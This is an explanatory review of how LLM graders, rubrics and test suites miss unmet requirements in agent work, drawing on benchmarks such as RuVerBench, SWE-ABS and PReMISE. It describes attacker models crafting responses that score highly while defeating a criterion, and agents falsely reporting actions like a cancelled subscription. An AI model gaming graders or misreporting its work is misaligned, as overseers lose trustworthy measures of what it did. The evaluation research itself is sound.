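# Do automated graders enforce every requirement of a multi-part task?

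## What does it mean for a grader to drop a requirement?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking through web pages, editing files or calling other software, and using the result of each action to choose the next. A short program can sometimes check whether the agent completed the task, for instance by looking up whether a database holds the right entry. But writing such a program for every task is slow, so developers often have a second language model read the record of the agent's work and return a verdict. Researchers call this second model, together with its prompt and any tools it can use, a judge, a verifier or a grader.

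*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for agents that operate smartphones, graders supply both the success rates in benchmarks and, increasingly, the reward signal in training. But most tasks worth giving to an agent contain several requirements, and a grader can pass a run that meets only some of them.

### Three clauses out of four

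Suppose a user tells an agent to buy black shoes in size 42 for under 80 dollars, with delivery by Friday. The request has four clauses, meaning requirements that someone can check separately and that can fail separately. The user wants all four, so the request as a whole is a conjunctive requirement, which is met only if every clause is met.

The agent opens a shop, filters for black and for size 42, picks a pair at 74 dollars and pays. It keeps the default shipping option at checkout, where the delivery date is shown as next Tuesday, and finishes by telling the user that the shoes are on their way. The grader confirms the colour, size and price, and passes the run. Delivery is a dropped clause because the agent did not meet it and the grader passed the run anyway. The run is a near miss because it met every other clause.

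The grader reads a record called the trajectory. *E-valuator* (2025), a paper on the error guarantees of such graders, defines it as the agent's sequence of actions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also includes what the agent saw, so a trajectory alternates between screenshots and actions from the first screen to the last. The same paper formally defines a grader as a function that takes the goal and the trajectory and returns a result, in the simplest case a yes or a no.

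Many graders use a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry points. A rubric for the shoes could have one item per clause, or a single compound criterion that covers all four clauses, such as "ordered the right shoes on the requested terms".

Rosset and colleagues base their yes-or-no label on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume that such a user would accept a price of $5.95 reported as $6, or a table booked through a different website, but not an unrequested warranty in the basket. So the agent doesn't have to follow every word of a request, but it does have to meet the Friday deadline if, say, the user has a wedding on Saturday.

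### Where the clause gets lost

A requirement can be lost before grading begins if the rubric omits it. If the rubric lists colour, size and price but not the delivery deadline, a grader that follows it will pass a run that misses the deadline. The checker in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which contains no language model, applied eight fixed rules to the runs of a simulated customer-support agent. It caught every example of four kinds of fault and no example of two others, because no rule required the tools to be used in the prescribed order and no rule checked the agent's reply to the customer. Such omissions are the fault of whoever wrote the rubric or rules. In the system of Rosset and colleagues, that is the grader itself, because it writes its own rubric.

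A grader can also drop a requirement when the rubric mentions delivery but the proof that delivery failed never reaches the model. In the shoe run, the delivery date appears on only one checkout screen. A grader that reads only the closing message doesn't see it, and a grader that looks at the last few screenshots may miss it. Rosset and colleagues found that giving the model every screenshot at once makes the relevant evidence hard to find in long runs. Mohammadi states the limit exactly. If a fault leaves the agent's reply unchanged, a grader that sees only the request and the reply receives the same input for the faulty run as for the correct one, so no model, however capable, can tell the two runs apart. This is still an error of the grader as a system, because what it sees of the run is part of its design.

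Some graders have the rule and the evidence and still accept a response that breaks the rule, which is a grading error in the strict sense. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong verdicts from leading models and names "partial satisfaction" as one of two main failure modes, in which the model treats fragments of evidence as fulfilling the whole criterion. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that instruction. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion was whether the assistant had kept its hidden instructions to itself. It had not, but the grader answered yes because the assistant had revealed no secrets.

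Wang and colleagues found the same problem in smartphone tasks when they examined runs that at least four of five grading methods had misjudged. When the methods used the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78 such runs, and in 71 of them the graders had passed a failure. In 27 cases the graders missed a constraint, such as a request for the *nearest* car park, and in another 27 they accepted incomplete work as complete. With GPT-5-mini the pattern reversed, and 30 of the 48 shared errors were successes that the graders had failed. These counts cover only errors that most of the methods shared, so they give no rate for ordinary runs, but they suggest that leniency depends partly on the underlying model.

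Even when a grader is told what to look for, it can score close to chance. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs in which the agent only read data on tasks that required it to change something. Graders tended to treat a long, busy sequence of actions as a sign of completion. An explicit checklist, stating that read-only requests cannot complete such a task, raised the score of the older model GPT-4o from 0.394 to 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

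Finally, a requirement can be dropped in the scoring even when the grader judges every clause correctly. Suppose a rubric gives three points each for colour, size and price and one point for delivery. If a run fails only on delivery, the grader correctly withholds that point, but the run still scores 0.9 and clears a pass mark of 0.8. The grader has made no error. Whoever chose weighted scoring over an all-or-nothing rule made delivery optional, perhaps without noticing. *Fara-7B* (2025), the report on a small computer-use model from Microsoft, describes a rubric grader that gives partial credit and counts any run scoring above 0.8 as successful, though two other graders also examined the runs before they entered the training data.

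Published error rates seldom distinguish between these cases, even though they need different fixes. A longer rubric won't help a grader that never sees the checkout page, and a stronger model will still pass incomplete work if the pass mark allows it.

### What the usual measures hide

Researchers score graders against human verdicts, or against a program that checks the true end state. Five measures recur.

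- The false positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the grader passes.
- The false negative rate is the share of truly successful runs that the grader fails.
- Precision is the share of passed runs that truly succeeded.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the successes that the grader passes and the failures that it fails, so a grader gains nothing by siding with the larger group.
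- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between grader and human beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

The meanings of "positive" and "negative" vary by source. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) uses "false positive" for an output that breaks the instruction but that the checker accepts, as in the list above. Mohammadi treats the grader as a fault detector, so there a false positive is a correct run that the grader flags.

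None of the five measures counts near misses separately, so they can hide how often a grader passes them. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 succeed, 40 fail badly and 20 are near misses, and the grader's only mistake is to pass half of the near misses.

| Type of run | Runs | Passed by the grader | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad failure | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Near miss | 20 | 10 | 10 |
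| Total | 100 | 50 | 90 |

The grader is 90% accurate overall, but it does no better than a coin flip on runs that miss exactly one clause. Its false positive rate is 10 out of 60, or 16.7%, and its false negative rate is zero. Its precision is 80% and its balanced accuracy is 91.7%. The observed agreement is 0.9 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 (0.4 × 0.5 for joint passes plus 0.6 × 0.5 for joint fails), so kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most researchers would be happy to report.

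The grader scores well because the 40 bad failures are easy to spot. If the agent improves so that 50 of its 60 failures are near misses, the same grader passes 25 of them, its false positive rate rises to 41.7%, and its accuracy drops to 75%.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined 15 automatic evaluators on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. All 15 accepted a larger share of failed runs from agents that were better at the tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.80). The evaluators built on language models wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, and 23 to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had. A single GPT-4o grader accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures depending on which agent produced them, so a false positive rate measured on one agent is a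 poor guide to the rate on another. It is natural to infer that stronger agents leave more near misses, but nobody counted the unmet requirements in these runs.

### Undoing one clause

The direct way to test whether a grader enforces a requirement is to take a successful run, change it so that it violates only that requirement, and see whether the verdict changes. In the shoe example, the tester takes a run with delivery on Thursday and changes the date to next Tuesday. If the grader still passes the run, it is not enforcing the deadline. Linguists call two items that differ in only one respect a minimal pair. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, testing graders on answers into which they had introduced one type of error at a time.

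The test needs a control, because a grader that fails everything would catch every unmet requirement. Mohammadi found that a grader built on a model with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the faulty runs, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs it saw, including all 100 correct ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, make it a rule to report sensitivity (how often the verdict changes when it should) only together with stability (how often it stays the same when it should). A grader could get a perfect score on stability by never changing its verdict, or on sensitivity by always changing it, without reading the answer. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a toolkit for stress-testing graders, also pairs a rewrite that clearly violates the rubric with changes of layout, wording and length that should not affect the score.

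For agent runs, Mohammadi's own experiment comes closest to the ideal. A scripted agent, correct by construction, handled refund requests at a simulated support desk. Mohammadi then altered one step, replayed the run and compared the verdicts on the faulty version and the correct original. The six kinds of fault, with 50 examples of each, included a refund without the required eligibility check and an invented promise at the end of the reply. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in the four categories that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the correct originals just as often, so its flags in those categories did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

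When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The grader went through all six steps, declared the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of the 41 misses, the grader mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted it.

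In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on desktop tasks. They altered runs that humans had confirmed as successful to create near misses, such as a file saved under an almost correct name or in a similar-looking folder. Their grader passed 12% of these and 94% of harmless variants with a resized window or an extra browser tab. So a grader can reject most near misses, at least when it first extracts the key requirements and picks out the relevant screenshots, as this one did.

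Results on written text are worse. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims so that they went further than the evidence allowed, and had three people confirm the direction of each edit. Seven models changed their verdict on about 32% of the edits that should have changed it, and kept it on 94.5% of those that should not. Some edits deleted the conditions under which a finding held, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to dropping a requirement, and the models changed their verdict on 37.9% of these. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of all the edits that should have changed it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of medical answers, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. I would not generalise much from that last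 figure, because the grader was a small model (Qwen2.5-7B), another small model wrote the answers, and some of the pairs may not have differed as intended.

Real agents also fail in ways that artificial faults don't reproduce, and no control removes this weakness. Mohammadi let a model drive the support agent for 60 episodes, and in 13 of them it stopped too early. The step-by-step grader caught 6 of these 13 early stops, compared with 44 of 50 that the experimenter had inserted. All seven that it missed ended with a reply that read as if the case had been resolved.

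One can also start from a criterion and search for an answer that violates it but still scores well. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) does this with three models. An attacker reads a criterion and writes a response designed to score highly while defeating the criterion's purpose. A grader scores the response from 0 to 10. A third model, which is shown neither the attack strategy nor the score, then judges whether the response is genuine or an exploit. The Verified Fool Rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and are judged to be exploits. With 500 attempts per criterion, the rate was 46.4% for the rubrics the project derived from human preferences. It fell to 36.0% after the researchers rewrote the criteria, for example by capping the score and by not letting a strength make up for a fault elsewhere.

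A response can therefore score high while violating a criterion, and such responses are fairly easy to produce deliberately. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary answers, which aren't written to deceive a grader. The third model is also fallible. When it called a response an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time. The comparison across rubrics from different sources is probably more useful. It indicates that several graders can agree on a verdict and still drop the same clause. Two sets with about equal agreement among graders had fool rates of 33% and 52%, while the set with the least agreement had the lowest rate, at 30%.

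## How reliably do graders check a single rubric item on long agent outputs?

Inserted faults and deliberate exploits show that graders can drop a requirement, but they don't show how often graders misjudge ordinary work. To measure that, people have to read real outputs, decide whether each one meets a given criterion, and compare their decisions with the grader's. Peng and colleagues did this for RuVerBench, a collection of 2,458 pairs of one output and one criterion. Of these pairs, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern the trajectories of coding agents. The reports average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The trajectories average 49,400 tokens, and some run to 180 turns.

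### How people labelled the outputs

The report criteria come from three earlier benchmarks, including *ResearchRubrics* (2025). The coding criteria come from *OctoBench* (2026), which has an automatically generated checklist for each task. The checklists cover every instruction the agent receives, whether from the user, the system prompt, the project's rule files or the tool descriptions. One item is whether the agent read a file before editing it.

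In each domain, a hired professional team and an internal group labelled every pair without seeing each other's answers. Their guideline required an output to meet every mandatory condition in a criterion, and mentioning a condition in passing wasn't enough. Labellers also couldn't treat a stated plan as proof that the agent had carried it out, or the lack of a visible violation as proof of compliance. The two sets of labels agreed on 90.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.808, and Peng and colleagues rechecked every disagreement before settling the final label. The work took about 500 hours.

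Peng and colleagues score graders by balanced accuracy because the labels are imbalanced. In coding, 698 of the 843 outputs meet their criterion, so a grader that passed everything would be right 82.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. They compute this measure for each of four categories of criterion in each domain and then average the four, so small categories count as much as large ones.

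### Scores close to those of people

They tested 18 models, most of them current in spring 2026.

| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that fail the criterion | 984 of 1,615 | 145 of 843 |
| Best grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 94.7 | GPT-5.4, 89.4 |
| Hired team | 95.40 | 94.76 |
| Internal group | 93.58 | 86.24 |
| Human reference (average of the two) | 94.49 | 90.50 |

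The best graders match people on reports and score about a point lower on coding. But the human score for coding is an average of two groups with quite different results. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and more than five points worse than the hired team. The comparison also favours the people, because their labels became the answer key wherever the two groups agreed. If both groups made the same mistake, they are marked right and a grader that disagrees is marked wrong.

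In coding, Peng and colleagues find that graders are weak on two categories of criteria, tools and rules. Tool criteria cover whether the agent called its tools with the right parameters and acted on the results, and rule criteria cover safety, project conventions and communication style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning and 72.1 on tools, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.3 and 64.7. To check such a criterion, a grader may have to inspect every relevant call in a long trajectory, because one violation among dozens of correct calls fails it. GPT-5.4 is an exception. It scored 89.7 on tools, and its lowest score was 86.4, on whether the agent had done the requested task. On reports, most models scored lower on logic and facts than on format.

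The coding scores are based on few failures. About 92 of the coding pairs, or 11%, involve tool criteria. If the 145 failures are spread evenly across categories, about 16 of these pairs fail, and catching one more raises a model's tool score by about three points. Many models are weak on tool criteria, so the weakness is probably real, but the order of closely ranked models may not be.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't determine the false positive rate, which matters most for dropped clauses. A grader that passes 99% of successes and 20% of failures scores 89.5, the same as one that passes 85% of successes and 6% of failures.

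### Fragments and extra conditions

Peng and colleagues found two main patterns in the wrong verdicts of leading models. The first was partial satisfaction, as with the leaked instruction. In another of their examples, a criterion required a table row about a study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row because it gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. Another criterion restricted a report to information from 2019 to 2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed the report because of its stated time frame, although some of the evidence was older. In a coding task, GPT-5.4 recognized that an agent had merged some repetitive tests, as the criterion required, but overlooked the ones it had left unmerged.

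In the second pattern, requirement expansion, the grader does the reverse and adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain. For example, one report described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code, as the criterion asked, but the grader, Claude Opus 4.7, failed the report for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard.

The standard prompt for reports already told graders to answer "no" if a response only partially addressed the criterion, but graders still sometimes passed responses that only partly met it. Peng and colleagues give examples of this error but no rate, so its frequency is unknown.

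The leading models also differ in strictness, and which ones are strict depends on the material. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 is strict and often treats a condition as binding when it is optional or was never triggered. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 are more permissive there and sometimes overlook a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini accept partial reasoning and near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 is strict about facts and formatting. A grader chosen for its strictness on code may therefore be lenient on reports.

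The three models seldom made the same errors, with an average overlap of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that mistakes depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the criterion. That conclusion may be slightly too strong. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two graders that each erred at random on a tenth of the pairs would overlap on about 5%. The observed figures are three to four times that, so some criteria seem to be hard for every model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that, on material that included essays and dialogues, language models tended to make mistakes in the same places as a cheaper type of grading model.

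### Stricter prompts

Peng and colleagues tried telling graders not to accept fragments, using six models on a fixed fifth of the data. Their strict prompt allowed a pass only if the output explicitly and completely satisfied the rubric item, and required a fail if anything was implicit, ambiguous, partial or missing. A flexible prompt told the grader to accept equivalent wording.

| Model | Coding, strict prompt | Coding, flexible prompt | Reports, strict prompt |
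|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 |

The figures are changes in points from the standard prompt. Peng and colleagues read them as a sign that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six at coding and lost 9.2 points. Another explanation is that a strict prompt helps a grader that was too lenient and harms one that was already strict enough. This would fit the profiles above, but the changes in overall score can't confirm it.

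The scores also depend on a small number of failures. A fifth of the coding data contains about 29. If they are spread evenly across the categories, planning has about three, and a different verdict on one of those shifts the overall score by roughly four points. Repeated runs of the same model on the same pairs varied by about a point or less, but that doesn't show how much the score would change with a different sample of pairs.

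Other benchmarks differ in how strictly they define a pass. The grader in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) must give zero for partial satisfaction and read words such as "every" and "at least" strictly. In *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise the underlying problem in professional tasks, the grader passes a criterion if the response addresses its substance, even imperfectly. The aim of not penalising a response for its vocabulary is reasonable, but the rule could also excuse a missing part. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark built on professional workbooks, instructs its grader to count a conditional criterion as met if the condition never arises. That rule addresses the mistake GPT-5.4 made in coding.

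In *ResearchRubrics*, agreement between graders and people was about 20 points lower when graders could also give a third verdict, "partially satisfied". Agreement was measured with macro-F1, which scores each verdict on how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict and how many of the true cases it finds, then averages the scores across verdicts. *DRBench Pro* (2026) compared three graders with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 judgments and also found higher agreement with two verdicts. But its two-verdict scores come from the same three-verdict answers, with "partially satisfied" counted as a fail. Merging two verdicts can only remove disagreements, so part of the gain comes from the merging itself. The results don't show that a middle option makes graders worse at telling a complete answer from an incomplete one.

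### What repeated votes can correct

A model can give different verdicts on the same output and rubric item from one call to the next, so developers sometimes ask it several times and take the majority verdict. In coding, three votes raised the six models' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and more than five votes added little. On reports, the gain never exceeded 1.2 points.

Taking the majority of three calls makes a grader more accurate on items it usually gets right and less accurate on items it usually gets wrong. If each call is independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is about 0.90 when *p* is 0.8 and about 0.22 when *p* is 0.3.

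Voting made GPT-OSS-120B more accurate on some coding pairs and less accurate on others. On the 80.2% of pairs where it was right more often than not, voting raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. On the other 19.8%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and 4.4% with five. Its overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes, but with nine it was 3.6 points lower than with one. Taking more votes won't correct a grader that regularly accepts partial work as complete.

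Votes from different models could in principle do better, since their errors overlap less. For *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had people label 506 criteria on which graders tended to disagree. When four models from several families gave the same verdict, it matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When they split, the majority was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the best single model. A split is therefore more useful for flagging a doubtful verdict than for deciding it by majority. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if all three leading models in its reference panel agree that it is.

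### The same test on chat answers

RubricEval is the closest counterpart to RuVerBench, with 3,486 criteria for chat answers, which are much shorter than agent outputs. Models supplied most of the labels. Four models first judged each answer against its whole list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which the models agreed. The same four then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and the 2,034 on which they now agreed became the Easy set. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the rest, and the 1,452 on which these two agreed became the Hard set. In a check of 160 criteria, people agreed with the labels 85.0% of the time.

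GPT-4o, for years a common choice of grader, had a balanced accuracy of 84.4 on the Easy set and 56.0 on the Hard set, close to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7 on the Hard set and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0. o3 scored highest, at 84.8, but it had helped decide the labels. These results don't show that chat answers are harder to grade than coding trajectories, because Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which capable models had disagreed, and RuVerBench has no such filter. Their method also excludes any criterion on which all four models initially made the same mistake, which would include cases where every grader overlooks the same clause.

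Pan and colleagues found that graders had most trouble with compositional instructions, which link requirements through "and", sequences or conditions, but this finding depends on the measure. Most models had their lowest macro-F1 on these instructions, while GPT-5.1 had its highest balanced accuracy on them in the Hard set (74.9, against 70.0 to 72.3 for the other types). Macro-F1 shifts with the proportion of passes and failures in the data, which may partly explain the apparent difficulty. The finding is also only indirect evidence about conjunctive requirements, because each item is a single criterion taken from a complex instruction, not a compound criterion.

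Having the grader write an explanation before its verdict helped more clearly, raising GPT-4.1 from 75.5 to 82.2 and Qwen2.5-32B from 69.0 to 77.4 on a sample from both sets. On both benchmarks, accuracy can also fall when the grader checks several criteria in one call, with the largest losses on coding trajectories.

### Criteria with several clauses

RuVerBench's main limitation is that Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combine several independent conditions, along with those that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check from the output. This made the labels reproducible, but the scores describe mostly single-clause items and may overstate how well a grader handles compound ones. A few compound items seem to remain, such as the table row that needed three pieces of information, which the grader passed while overlooking the required fields.

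The filtering probably affects the scores. On *ResearchRubrics*, before any such filtering, GPT-5 and two other leading models of 2025 reached a macro-F1 of only 0.72 to 0.76 when choosing between two verdicts. On RuVerBench, which draws on the same source, even the small GPT-OSS-20B from that year had a balanced accuracy of 85.6 on reports. The measures and the reports differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but better models alone don't explain the gap.

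Compound criteria are common. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had models examine 1,135 criteria that physicians had written for a medical benchmark. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of them as combining requirements that could be scored separately, while a majority of five models flagged 11.3%. In *GDP.xlsx*, 39 tasks have one criterion that requires every item in a set and another that forbids items outside it.

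Graders seem to handle compound criteria less well. *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (2026), a study of practical medical exams, notes that models can be too permissive when a criterion joins several elements with "and". They also sometimes read "or" as "and", which makes them too strict. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a similar problem with agent trajectories, where a grader asked a compound question often focuses on the factor that stands out most in the prompt. These observations are consistent with graders accepting partly satisfied criteria, but neither provides an error rate for compound items.

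Two newer datasets come closer to ordinary use. One is *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, in which people graded every criterion on 128 trajectories. A grader that saw the whole trajectory agreed with them on 86% of criteria, and its errors were split about evenly between lenient (79) and strict (69). These figures imply roughly 1,060 criteria, and people gave the runs an average score of 0.70, so the grader passed about a quarter of the criteria that people had failed. A second grader looked at one screenshot at a time and counted a criterion as met if any screenshot showed evidence for it. It made 188 lenient errors. This scoring rule lets partly met criteria pass, because evidence for one part on a single screen is enough.

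The largest such test comes from Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*. They took 24 investment-banking tasks, in which agents produce spreadsheets and presentations, and kept all 2,464 criteria of the expert rubrics. Two bankers judged each criterion, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the labels. Gandalf, the grader that Dücker and colleagues built, opens the agent's files and chooses its own checks. Agent-as-a-Judge, an older system, follows a more fixed procedure. Their error counts convert to these rates:

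| Grader and model | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 6.8% | 89.7% |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Gandalf, GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.7% | 16.3% | 90.5% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 35.6% | 9.7% | 77.3% |

Gandalf has almost the same balanced accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash as with GPT-6.1-Sol, but it passes five times as many unmet criteria with Gemini 3 Flash. Compared with GPT-5.4, the newer GPT-6.1-Sol passes fewer unmet criteria but rejects many more that the agent met. For someone worried about graders overlooking clauses, the first column matters more than any overall score, though that column mixes simple and compound criteria.

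Dücker and colleagues sort the errors by type of check, not by number of clauses. One of the hardest types was tracing a value between two places, such as a spreadsheet and the slide where it appears. The four systems they compared erred on 14.1% to 28.8% of these criteria. Gandalf's error rate was 15.4%, compared with 4.9% for confirming that the required sections, files and columns were present. So a list of required parts is not necessarily hard to check if the grader can open the files and look for each one.

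## Do tests and model graders catch missing requirements in code?

Graders can run code, unlike a research report or a slide deck, so most coding benchmarks use tests. These are short programs that call the agent's code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent doesn't see the tests while it works. Other graders are language models that read the patch (the agent's changes to the code) or try out the finished program. Some developers combine these methods, for example by having models write or review the tests.

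A test suite usually applies the all-or-nothing rule, since a patch must pass every test, but it enforces only the requirements that someone wrote a test for.

### Clauses without a test

In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, each task is a real issue (a problem report) from an open-source Python project. The agent must write a patch that resolves it. The tests come from the pull request (a proposed change to a project) in which human developers fixed the same issue. The patch must make certain failing tests pass, and other tests that already pass must keep passing. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that 93 software developers screened for OpenAI, looking for unclear issues and tests that would reject correct solutions.

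One issue asked for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn to handle missing data in its inputs *x* and *y*. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UTBoost* that the original test covered only missing data in both inputs. When they added a test with missing data in *x* alone, a patch that had passed the original test raised an error.

To find such cases, the researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests, then reviewed by hand any test on which an agent's patch and the human fix got different results. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and the 300-task SWE-bench Lite. On these tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches in Lite (28.4%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (15.7%) were wrong. These rates don't cover the other tasks, where the extra tests found no gap. The paper's often-quoted total of 345 wrong patches also includes some that passed because the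 benchmark's software parsed the test logs incorrectly.

SWE-bench also skips some existing tests, because it runs only the test files the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran every test file on 877 passing patches from three agents, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then built PatchDiff, which prompts a model to write tests on which the human fix and the agent's patch behave differently. It found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

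A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: resolves the issue but breaks something else | 11 |
| Wrong: resolves only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: makes an unrelated harmful change | 3 |
| Wrong: contains a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Undecidable from the issue and the project | 51 |

The six partial fixes are the closest match to a missing requirement. One was meant to stop a clustering routine from crashing when a setting was a fraction between 0 and 1, but the patched routine still crashed for some fractions. If the sample is representative, partial fixes make up about 2.3% of all passing patches (6/77 × 29.6%), although six cases are too few for a precise rate and PatchDiff will have missed others. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from behaviour the agent had added, and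 in only 4 from a change it had left out.

### Estimates from 1% to 20%

The largest audit, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found far more. It examined 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code that the human fix affects, then wrote deliberately faulty versions of that fix that still passed the tests, and added tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

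| Method | Patches examined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests from *UTBoost*, applied to the *SWE-ABS* patches | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| All existing developer tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and manual inspection | 877 | 11.0% (estimate) |
| Strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The estimates vary partly because some teams looked harder than others and partly because they counted different things as requirements. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. If those 100 are typical, about 7% of all passing patches were incomplete. But they called a patch incomplete when it handled the main case and overlooked edge conditions, which the issue may never have mentioned.

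In their own leading example, the issue is a request for Django, a web framework, to pass a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only text passwords, and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. Those patches fail if someone sets a number as the password. A careful programmer would probably have handled this, but the request doesn't mention it.

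Stronger tests can also be too strict. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the human fix, and the team had to correct those tests by hand. When those tasks are excluded, the strengthened tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%.

Tests also miss requirements on harder tasks. SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with larger code changes, has 731 public tasks, and the same strengthening method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Software engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%. The other common faults, such as tests that enforce details missing from the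 prompt, put the agent at a disadvantage. Reviewers looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so they may have missed weak tests elsewhere. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

Graders can also miss a requirement because the task never triggers it. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) studied agent skills, which are reusable documents that tell an agent how to do a type of work. The study turned each document into separate rules, such as using formulas when adding calculated values to a spreadsheet. Benchmark runs from five combinations of agent and model triggered only 38.7% to 45.5% of these rules on average. Passing the benchmark is therefore no evidence that the agent follows the untriggered rules.

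### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers apply standards that neither the issue nor the tests contain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with human code review, first by its own staff and then by maintainers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, and none was ready to merge. The agent had often implemented the core function correctly, but the pull requests had problems with test coverage, formatting or general code quality.

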